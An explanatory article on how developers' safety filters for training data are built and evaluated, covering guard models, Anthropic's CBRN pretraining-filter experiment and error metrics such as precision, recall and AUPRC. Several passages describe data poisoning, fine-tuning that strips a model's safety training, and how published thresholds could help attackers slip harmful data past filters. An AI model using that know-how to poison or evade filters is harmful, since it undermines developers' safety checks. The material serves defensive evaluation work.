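# How AI developers' safety filters are tested against adversarial training data

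## What a safety filter does and where it sits in training

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns what it knows, and much of how it behaves, from its training text. Text from the open web includes hate speech, pornography, encouragement to self-harm and guides to fraud, so many developers run a safety filter over their data before training. The filter scores text against a content policy, then keeps it, removes it or escalates it to a slower, more careful check. Similar systems screen the messages people send to a finished model and the model's replies.

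A sample, also called a row, is one record in a dataset, such as a web document or a question with its answer. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model processes text. Filters mostly classify each sample as a whole, whereas training adjusts the model token by token.

### From collected text to a finished model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of general text. The text usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or from a cleaned version of it such as C4 or FineWeb. Modern pretraining datasets hold at least hundreds of millions of documents, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models trained without certain biology texts would stay ignorant of the subject. That is too many documents to check by hand, so the first filter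 is automatic and runs between the crawl and the training run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) outlines one such process, in which the developers removed duplicate and near-duplicate sequences, then used filters to remove sexual content and to remove or redact personal data.

Developers next fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of data, often questions paired with answers, to teach it a task or a manner of responding. Some companies sell this as a service. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides the service into two stages. The provider first aligns the model, which includes training it to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tunes the aligned model on data that a customer uploads. The customer controls only this data, which the provider may filter or alter before using it.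 Providers do not usually repeat the alignment training afterwards, because repeating it for every customer would cost too much and could spoil the result the customer paid for. The safety of the fine-tuned model therefore depends heavily on the provider's check of the uploaded data.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is closing its own fine-tuning service. It notified developers on 7 May 2026, and according to its *Deprecations* page, even active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. AI developers still fine-tune their own models, so they will still need to filter fine-tuning data after the service closes.

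After a model is deployed, a filter can act on what users type and what the model generates. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, points out that similar classifiers can filter both this text and training data. It suggests using a small, fast classifier in production and a larger, slower one offline, where no user is waiting for a reply.

Filters on a deployed model and filters on training data fail in different ways, so neither can replace the other. When a deployed filter misses something, the failure affects one exchange, and the operator can change the filter the next day. A harmful document that slips into training affects the model itself, and *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites a large literature on how hard it is to make a model unlearn something. But if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers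 that make up the trained model), anyone can run the model without the deployed filters. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data for this reason, though they found that their models could still use the missing biology when a prompt supplied it.

### Policy, score, threshold, action

A safety filter judges text against a policy that defines what counts as harmful. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) separates "toxic" pages, which promote or enable harm, from "topical" ones, which discuss the same subjects neutrally. Suicide-prevention advice, for example, shares much of its vocabulary with pages that romanticise suicide, and it doesn't fit well into either class if the policy has only "safe" and "toxic".

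The filter then gives the text a score, such as an estimated probability that the text breaks the policy. The filter acts when the score is above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topic. They searched every training document for those terms and kept, without further review, any that contained fewer than two. About 91.6% of pretraining documents passed this step. In the fuller version of the pipeline, a small classifier trained on some 198,000 labelled examples gives each remaining document a probability, and documents above the threshold are removed from the training set. The classifier stage took an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training.

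The word list alone removed 9.36% of documents from the annealing data, a smaller and more specialised set that the model trains on last. Adding the second-stage classifier reduced this to 4.96%, so nearly half of the documents the word list had caught were kept.

Developers can also rewrite or tag unsafe text instead of removing it. Maini and colleagues scored text from 0 to 5, using the higher of two classifiers' scores because they preferred flagging too much to flagging too little. They then had a language model rewrite harmful passages with context and warnings. They also used samples that scored 4 or 5 to create dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In another variant, they left unsafe text in the data but tagged it as potentially unsafe, so that the model could learn to associate the tag with such content and avoid it.

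### Counting a filter's errors

In an invented example, people label 1,000 samples and find 40 of them harmful. A filter then checks the same samples.

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Harmless | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, here 32 of 40 (80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 48 of 960 (5%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 32 of 80 (40%). Precision is this low even with a 5% false positive rate because harmless items far outnumber harmful ones.

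F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / (0.40 + 0.80) ≈ 0.53

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays near the lower of the two, so a filter with excellent recall and very low precision still gets a poor F1. But a filter that flags everything can score well if most of the test items are malicious. One test set in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a comparison of classifiers for screening prompts, is 97% malicious, so a classifier that flags every item in it would reach an F1 of 0.985.

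### Word lists, small classifiers and guard models

The filter that needs the least computation is a word list. According to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), a survey of 55 technical reports, the most studied list is a lexicon of mostly sexual terms that was used to build C4. Any sentence containing a listed word counts as toxic. Looking up strings needs no special hardware and is easy to split across machines. But the filter checks only vocabulary, so it flags sex education along with pornography and misses harmful text written in ordinary words.

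Small trained classifiers work from examples. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, such a classifier never takes in the policy. It infers a boundary from thousands of texts that people have labelled under the policy, and a change of policy means training it again. What it can recognise follows from those texts. Mendu and colleagues tried HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, on web pages covering five kinds of harm, and its recall was 0.29. After they trained the same model further on their own categories, recall rose to 0.78. (A prompted GPT-4 model had labelled both the training and the test pages, so the second figure partly measures agreement with that model.)

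Guard models are language models that developers have trained or prompted to act as safety filters. Some take the policy as part of their input, so a developer can revise the rules by editing a document. OpenAI recommends this approach for new or fast-changing harms and for subjects with too few examples to train a classifier, but says a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its two models of this kind reports that the larger one labeled 46.3% of texts correctly under several policies at once. This is a strict measure, since one wrong label fails the whole text.

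Safety filters vary widely in price and speed. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, a support vector machine, an old and simple kind of classifier, took 3.4 milliseconds to screen each prompt and cost $0.17 per million prompts. A two-billion-parameter language model trained for the same job took 48.5 milliseconds and cost $13.54 per million. Their F1 scores were 0.96 and 0.97, but the test prompts resembled the training prompts, which made them easier to classify. Guard models that write out their reasoning before the verdict are even slower. *RealGuard* (2026) measured one at 792 milliseconds, compared with 57 to 64 for others of the same size that skip the written reasoning.

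A delay of 792 milliseconds is an annoyance in a chat service, but with training data the time per text determines what is feasible. Filtering a hundred million texts one after another would take about four days at 3.4 milliseconds per text, 66 days at 57, and two and a half years at 792. Only the orders of magnitude mean much, because real runs work in parallel, web documents are longer than prompts, and the timings come from different machines.

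Bigger models are not reliably better filters, either. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a 0.3-billion-parameter classifier whose average F1 score on prompts is within 1.7 points (out of 100) of the best guard model tested, with up to 16 times the throughput. In the same comparison, ShieldGemma-27B, the largest model, did substantially worse than several smaller ones. This result counts against the Columbia proceedings' use of ShieldGemma-27B as their example of a stronger filter for offline use.

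Developers usually reduce the computation needed by running different kinds of filter in sequence. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, high-recall classifiers to find relevant content, and a reasoning model reviews only what they flag. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computation in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran all three kinds of filter on the same Common Crawl sentences, using two word lists, two small classifiers and three guard models. An advertisement for cannabis sweets passed both lists and both classifiers, but two guard models labelled it unsafe and the third labelled it controversial. One small classifier flagged a sentence about how warts are examined. Each guard model flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of the 257,210 sentences that no list or classifier had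 flagged. More than two thirds of the flags from one guard model, Llama-Guard, concerned intellectual property or privacy, which the lists and classifiers were never meant to cover, so those flags reflect a difference in policy rather than better recognition.

Two human annotators would have kept most of what both groups flagged: 88.5% for the lists and classifiers and 91.3% for the guard models. These are not error rates for the web at large, because the 500 sentences over-represented cases on which the systems disagreed, and the annotators had to weigh the harm of removing a text as well as the harm of keeping it. They do show how much a count of "errors" depends on who labels the samples and what they are asked.

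### How harmful text reaches training data

Much of it is ordinary web content. Mendu and colleagues classed 4.1% of Common Crawl pages as toxic, along with 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb, although the latter two had already gone through keyword filters. These estimates come from a prompted language model. Its precision was 0.87 on a test set with a high proportion of harmful pages, and would probably be lower on a random sample of the web.

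Harmful examples can also enter training data through careless collection. A company may upload examples from its own business, some of them harmful, without checking them or being able to. Huang and colleagues consider this more common than deliberate abuse. The company may not notice anything wrong afterwards, because the harmful examples weaken the model's refusals but barely change its accuracy on the intended task. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes a subtler case of imperfect curation, in which an organisation wants a politically balanced model but accidentally over-represents one side. This can happen even if no single article in the dataset is objectionable.

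Someone who wants to change the model may also construct training data deliberately. Bowen and colleagues distinguish a customer who assembles a whole fine-tuning set for this purpose from an outsider who plants text on the web and hopes that developers will collect it. The outsider controls far less of the data but may not need much. In a presentation published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev says that about 0.001% of the data is enough to induce failures, or a thousand documents in a hundred million.

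People don't write ordinary web pages with a safety filter in mind, so the filter's recall on one sample of pages is a fair guide to its recall on the next. But someone who wants harmful data to get through will choose items that the filter passes, and recall on ordinary pages is little help in predicting recall on those items. Testers therefore use adversarial test sets, whose items they have chosen or written to make a filter err.

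### What a verdict on a sample leaves open

Developers want to know whether a filter's verdict on a sample predicts what the model will learn from it. All the measures above instead compare the verdict with a human label on the same text.

The link between what a filter removes and what a model learns can be strong over a whole corpus. When O'Brien and colleagues removed the flagged biology documents, the resulting models lacked the knowledge and resisted relearning it through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on the subject. The link is weaker for a single sample, because cutting, packing and masking may mean that the model trains on it in fragments. A disclaimer that made a document acceptable may then end up in a different training sequence from the passage it qualifies. Maini and colleagues asked that every sentence of their rewritten texts be safe when read in isolation, which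 a single score for an entire document does not test.

A filter could also classify every sample correctly and still give no warning that fine-tuning will weaken a model's safety training. Huang and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on entirely benign data had this effect.

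## The filters developers say they run on training data

If harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, a company that fine-tunes models for customers has reason to check the finished model as well as the uploaded data. Microsoft checks both on Azure, its cloud service, according to documentation from March 2025. Azure evaluates the training data automatically while importing it, and the job fails if the data contains harmful content above a set severity level. The customer gets a message naming the kinds of harm and pays nothing for the failed job. If the data passes, Azure trains the model and then tests it for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

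*RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a question on a Microsoft forum, quotes an error message that reads "violence (70)" and introduces the line numbers of some harmful lines. Each line of a typical fine-tuning file holds one complete example, so Azure seems to judge every example separately and then reject the whole file. The message doesn't include the number of flagged lines at which a file fails. Ayala's organisation needed the violent examples to train a classifier. It already had approval to change the content filters on its deployed models, but Azure still rejected its training data.

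As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, described a check on the finished model but none on the uploaded data. OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, propaganda and instructions for self-harm. If too many test examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category failed. Each category has its own pass threshold, which the guide does not give.

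Huang and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google both began to filter uploaded fine-tuning files with guard models after researchers showed that harmful examples could undo a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum about GPT-4.1 models, a customer says that OpenAI has never clearly explained what triggers the error "unsafe training file". The customer in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* had first run the dataset through OpenAI's public moderation model, which flagged hardly anything, and asked whether OpenAI applies a stricter filter to fine-tuning data or adds up the risk across all the samples in a file. If it adds up the risk, the filter is partly a dataset-level check, and testing samples one at a time could not predict whether it will reject a file.

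Huang and colleagues also report error rates for one moderation model, which are now mainly of historical interest. The model missed 7.71% of harmful data and removed 3.64% of harmless data. At those rates, it would leave about 8 harmful samples and remove about 33 harmless ones from an upload of 1,000 samples, 100 of them harmful. These rates don't measure the accuracy of the filters that OpenAI and Google run on their own services.

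OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, so its checks apply to fewer customers over time. Since 2 July, it has accepted new fine-tuning jobs only from organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they were built on, so the results of these checks will matter for some time after the checks end.

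### Moderation models that developers publish

Developers can use OpenAI's free public moderation model to screen data before uploading it. The model replaced a text-only series that OpenAI retired in October 2025. According to OpenAI's documentation from November 2026, it accepts text and images and returns an overall flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm.

Nine of the public moderation model's categories are also among the 13 that OpenAI uses to test fine-tuned models. The other four in that test are propaganda, advice that breaks OpenAI's policies and two classes of sensitive data, none of which the moderation model scores. OpenAI does not say which list, if either, it applies to uploaded files. The mismatch may explain some of the surprise rejections, because a dataset could be clean in every category the moderation model scores and still break a rule it doesn't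 cover.

OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind the scores, so developers who set a threshold may need to adjust it later. A developer who filtered a large dataset in batches over several months could therefore apply a different standard to each batch. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful request. Developers include refusals in training data to make a model safer, and a filter that removed every flagged sample would discard some of them. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

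The guide gives no error rates. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*, a separate sheet on the September 2024 version, reports better accuracy than the previous model across forty languages. Even full error rates for this model would only roughly indicate how well OpenAI's training filters work, since OpenAI does not say that it uses the public model on its own training data.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about pretraining data

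The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of that summary.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a completed example, last updated on 2 September, the day before the model's release in the EU. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model at the time, on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, as well as images, audio and video. The text came from Common Crawl, partnerships, OpenAI's own web crawler, people's use of ChatGPT and other products, and synthetic data from older OpenAI models. OpenAI says it filtered the text "for quality and safety".

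OpenAI's most specific statement about method concerns illegal content. It says the measures "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers, which does not commit OpenAI to using any of them. Hash-matching compares a short fingerprint of a file with the fingerprints of files already known to be illegal. Plenty of harmful text that a developer would want to keep out of training is lawful to publish. OpenAI gives no thresholds or error rates, and does not say whether it judges whole documents or smaller pieces. The form requires only a "general description of measures taken", so this answer may well be sufficient.

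The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has one sentence on filtering, which says that the data went through OpenAI's processing pipeline, "including to reduce personal information". OpenAI is far more exact about the finished model, reporting that resistance to one kind of prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material the model reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

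OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. According to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish news report on the ChatGPT version of GPT-6.2, OpenAI again filtered the training data to reduce personal information. The public description of the filtering therefore seems to have changed little over the autumn.

Anthropic also describes the filters on its deployed Claude models. According to the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Fable 5.1's safeguards wrongly block fewer uses than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's account of its training data has been stable. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi found no meaningful difference between the training summary for the next version, released in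 November, and earlier ones.

Developers have a reason to keep some of this private, since exact thresholds would help anyone trying to write harmful data that passes the filter. That reason is much weaker for error rates measured on ordinary web text, which outsiders could use to judge how well a filter works without learning how to evade it.

### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Anthropic has published a much fuller account of one experiment. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, August 2025) describes removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from pretraining data and then training models from scratch on the rest. It does not report that Anthropic has trained any released Claude model on data filtered this way.

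They preferred removing documents to tagging them. Maini and colleagues tried tagging as one variant, but a model that trains on tagged text still learns its contents, so a user might later find a way to extract them.

Chen and colleagues tried six ways of scoring documents, and the two that did best were guard models. One was a small language model, much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. The other was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they gave a written policy and asked to flag violations. They also tested a second prompt, with a policy that focused on a different aspect of CBRN.

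Another method, holdout loss, compares how well two language models predict a document word by word. One is an ordinary model, and the other was given a lot of harmful CBRN text, either through fine-tuning or as examples in its prompt. If the second model predicts the document much better, the document probably resembles the harmful text. This method also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it took a lot of compute too.

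The two methods that take the least compute need no large language model. FastText, a simple classifier, learns from single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The other method scored each document by how densely it used names from a list associated with CBRN weapons.

Chen and colleagues had no documents with known labels to compare the methods on, so they generated some. For harmless documents, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. For harmful ones, they had a version of the same model that does not refuse requests answer questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons.

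On these documents, the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.96 and the fine-tuned small model had 0.94. Chen and colleagues did not score the list of names, which they designed to catch only some of the harm. The test was probably easier than the real task. An answer to an exam question stays on one subject, while a web page may contain one dangerous paragraph in a long, harmless article. A language model also wrote every test document, whereas people wrote most of the web pages in a typical pretraining corpus.

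### The cost of reading every document

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored better, but running it over the entire pretraining corpus would have taken too much computation, so Chen and colleagues used the fine-tuned small model.

A common approximation shows how quickly the cost grows. A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read one token, and about six per parameter to train on it. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.) For a filter with n parameters, a model in training with N parameters and a corpus of D tokens:

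cost of filtering / cost of training ≈ 2nD / 6ND = n / 3N

Running a filter as large as the model being trained would add about a third to the compute needed for training. A filter one hundredth that size would add about 0.3%.

OpenAI gives 10 trillion tokens as the lower bound for the size of GPT-6 Astra's text corpus. On a thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a filter with one billion parameters would process that many tokens in about 14 hours, and a filter with 100 billion parameters would take about 58 days. These filter sizes are hypothetical, since Anthropic does not give the sizes of its classifiers.

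Filtering takes more compute than the formula gives, for two reasons. A prompted classifier has to read the policy as well as the document, so a policy as long as the average document doubles the amount of text it processes, unless the developer can store and reuse the computation for the policy. The filter must also read the documents it removes, so it processes a larger corpus than the model trains on. However, a developer can save the scores, then change the threshold or train a second model on the same corpus without running the filter again.

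The extra computation would have produced a small gain on the synthetic test. If each classifier's precision and recall were equal, the F1 scores would mean that the large model missed 4 of every 100 harmful documents and the small one missed 6. Whether catching two more is worth many times the computation depends on how much damage a missed document does, which F1 scores don't measure.

Chen and colleagues built two variants from the fine-tuned classifier. One ran the list of names in parallel with the classifier to flag documents. The other was a two-step filter that added the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, much as OpenAI adds a reasoning model to its small classifiers.

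They also read some of the flagged documents and found that these contained the kind of CBRN information they wanted to remove. This is useful evidence about the filter's precision on real data, but not about its recall, because any harmful documents it missed would be among those it passed.

### What filtering did to the trained models

Chen and colleagues then trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Otherwise the filtered model might have done worse simply because it had less training data.

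They measured harmful knowledge with WMDP questions. As each question has four possible answers, a model that guesses at random gets 25% right, so they counted only accuracy above that level:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − 25%) / (unfiltered accuracy − 25%)

A score of 1 means that filtering made no difference, and a score of 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing. For ordinary prose and code, the score is based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It equals 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to the unfiltered model's, so a filtered model with 1% higher perplexity would score 0.99.

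Adding the list of names to the fine-tuned classifier did not consistently improve it, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents containing those names. The two-step filter did worse than the fine-tuned classifier with or without the list. Models trained on data it had filtered scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data, although the prompted classifier had ranked first on the synthetic documents.

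Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations. Real pretraining documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones for the test results to carry over to them. What counts as harmful may also be hard to describe in a prompt and easier for a model to learn from labelled examples. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. The slight rise may be noise, but the lack of any benefit is harder to dismiss, because the fine-tuned classifier did produce a benefit when used alone. A developer who relied on the F1 scores would have paid for a large model and ended up with a worse filter.

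They chose the fine-tuned classifier by itself. With the threshold at 0.939, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing would score 25%, so the margin above guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction they report. The models were medium-sized, and even the unfiltered one scored close to guessing, so there was little hazardous knowledge to remove. The result does not show how much the same filter would remove from a larger model that had learned more.

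At that threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in any of their tests of ordinary ability, which covered prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and chemistry and biology. They expected an overly aggressive filter to hurt chemistry and biology first, because those subjects are closest to the material it is meant to remove. When they did filter too aggressively, worse performance in those subjects was the main harm they saw. The mathematics results were noisy, with filtering helping at some thresholds and hurting at others.

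The threshold of 0.939 is specific to one classifier and one corpus, so another developer could not simply copy it. Its practical effect depends on the classifier's recall and false positive rate on real pretraining documents, which Chen and colleagues could not measure because they had no labelled set of those documents. They also did not establish how much of the lost capability someone could restore by fine-tuning the filtered model on harmful text, which O'Brien and colleagues tested on their own models.

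## How a filter's errors are measured

To make the kind of labelled test set that Chen and colleagues lacked, a developer has to collect text, write a policy, have people or language models label every item according to that policy, and resolve their disagreements. The filter then scores the same items, and the developer compares its results with the labels. Each of these steps affects the final figures.

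### Building a labelled test set

Mendu and colleagues built a test set from whole web pages, starting with a million random pages from Common Crawl. A random sample of a few hundred would have contained very few harmful pages, so the researchers used a GPT-4 model with a deliberately over-inclusive prompt to narrow the million to about 50,000 candidates. They drew pages from every topic in their policy. Two specialists labelled the pages independently, discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines. The finished set has 491 pages, including some unrelated ones for variety.

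This method saves a lot of labelling, but harmful pages that the GPT-4 prompt missed were unlikely to enter the set. Recall measured on these pages is therefore probably too high, especially for a filter built on a similar model. Some categories are also very small. Only 12 pages promote self-harm, and the researchers' own filter caught 10 of them, a recall of 83%. With so few pages, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

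Testers usually report how often their annotators agreed, corrected for chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each call 90% of items harmless, they will agree on 82% of items by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their kappa is only 0.44. Mendu and colleagues report 0.77 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha.

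Many labels in widely used test sets are disputable. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training and testing guard models, and agreed with the original label on 72.5% of them. Another 15.2% were marked safe in the dataset but judged harmful by the annotators, and the remaining 12.3% were marked harmful but judged safe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed 1,420 items on which its guard model had disagreed with benchmark labels, and judged the label wrong in 77% of the apparent misses and 3% of the apparent false alarms. The reviewers had an interest in siding with their own model and looked only at its apparent errors, so 77% is not an error rate for the benchmarks as a whole.

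*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that language models also disagree when used as annotators, with any two disagreeing on 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, a set of questions paired with answers. If 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect filter will score 90% accuracy, and a filter that shares the annotators' mistakes can score higher.

Annotators also disagree because they follow different policies. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model with a third label, "controversial", which the user can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On most datasets, the better of the two modes had a higher F1 than a version with only two labels. The gains were substantial on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, two test sets with more permissive labelling rules. A filter's score therefore depends partly on how closely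 its policy matches the one used to label the test set.

### When harmful documents are rare

Suppose a developer filters 1,000,000 documents, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. The filter has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 950 of the harmful documents, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. It removes 10,940 documents in all, and under 9% of them are harmful.

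*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the general formula. If π is the share of items that are harmful (the base rate):

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

With recall and the false positive rate held at 95% and 1%, precision depends entirely on the base rate:

| Share of documents that are harmful | Precision |
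|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 99.0% |
| 4.1% (toxic pages in Common Crawl, as Mendu and colleagues estimate) | 80.2% |
| 1% | 49.0% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% |

Developers rarely know the base rate exactly. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, which would be sensible for training data too.

Low precision may be acceptable in pretraining. In the example, the developer removes 95% of the harmful documents and loses 1% of the harmless text, which a large corpus can usually spare. The loss is more serious if it falls mostly on particular subjects, as it did on chemistry and biology when Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively. Low precision is also a bigger problem if people have to check every flagged document, since they would read 11 or 12 for each harmful one.

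Recall is much harder to measure than precision when harmful documents are rare. A developer can estimate precision by reading a few hundred flagged documents. But the filter in the example passes 989,060 documents, of which 50 are harmful, so someone sampling them at random would have to read almost 20,000, on average, for each miss they found.

### Moving the threshold

The same filter can have very different error rates at different thresholds. The invented figures below use the same million documents, and the middle row repeats the example above.

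| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% | 0.04 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 0.16 |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44.5% | 0.57 |

The high threshold gives the best F1, but the filter misses 20 times as many harmful documents there as at the low threshold. A developer who wants to remove crude language might accept that, but the threshold with the highest F1 would be a poor choice for one who wants to remove instructions for making weapons.

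Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even less useful here. A filter that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate on these documents. Even on balanced test sets, accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a filter makes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators on seven benchmarks, with about as many harmful items as harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. Their accuracies were 54% and 68%.

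High precision can be misleading too. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), one model had a precision of 72.3% on a hate-speech dataset but a recall of 6.1%, so it missed about 94% of the hateful posts.

### Ranking measures and single-threshold measures

F1 describes a filter at one threshold, while the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) describes how well the filter's scores rank harmful items above harmless ones. To compute AUPRC, a tester sorts the items by score, lowers the threshold one item at a time, and plots precision against recall at each step. The area is 1 if every harmful item scores higher than every harmless one.

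A filter can rank items perfectly and still fail at its default threshold. Suppose it gives two harmful texts scores of 0.4 and 0.3, and two harmless ones 0.2 and 0.1. Its AUPRC is 1, but at a default threshold of 0.5 it catches neither harmful text. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch both without flagging the harmless ones.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report both measures for 13 guard models, including their own, LLaDA-Guard. Most guard models read a text and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides some of the text's tokens and measures how well it can restore them, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. Its score is the difference between the two:

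score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

The table below gives results for five of the models. AUPRC and F1 are averages over six test sets, multiplied by 100, and F1 uses a threshold of 0.5. The last column gives results on a separate set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

| Guard model | AUPRC | F1 | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
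|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.06 | 82.75 | 19.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.73 | 84.83 | 23.0% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.66 | 84.91 | 12.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.34 | 78.05 | 5.2% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 71.83 | 35.65 | 2.0% |

Of the 13 models, LLaDA-Guard ranked first on F1 but fifth on AUPRC, while Qwen3Guard 8B ranked first on AUPRC but fourth on F1. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard 8B led LLaDA-Guard by 5 points on AUPRC but trailed it by almost 9 on F1. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe. This may explain part of its low F1 on ToxicChat, where the labelling rules were permissive.

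LLaDA-Guard leads WildGuard by 0.08 points on F1, far too little to matter given how many labels are disputable. The difference in the last column is much larger, with WildGuard wrongly flagging almost twice as many harmless prompts as LLaDA-Guard.

The comparison also helps explain ShieldGemma-27B's poor F1 in *GLiGuard*. An unsuitable threshold can make F1 very low even when AUPRC is high. On one test set, for example, the smallest ShieldGemma had an AUPRC of 90.94 and an F1 of 26.19. But ShieldGemma-27B also had the lowest average AUPRC of the 13 models, so a better threshold would only partly fix its F1.

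AUPRC is more relevant to a developer who can label a sample of their own data and choose a threshold, while F1 is more relevant to someone who will use a guard model at its default setting. Lek and colleagues defend the 0.5 threshold by arguing that the share of harmful items is often unknown in practice, which makes it hard to choose a better one.

The best threshold depends on that share. LLaDA-Guard flags a text when its score is above 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5 and assumes that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. If a share π of texts is harmful and both kinds of error cost the same, the threshold should be:

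ln((1 − π) / π)

For a base rate of 0.1%, this is ln 999, or about 6.9, so the filter should flag a text only when its unadjusted probability exceeds 0.999. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, the threshold should be lower.

This calculation works only if the filter is well calibrated, so that it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Lek and colleagues report 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard 8B. Developers can often reduce the gap after training. Hu fitted one scaling number per model, which cut the calibration error of general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts.

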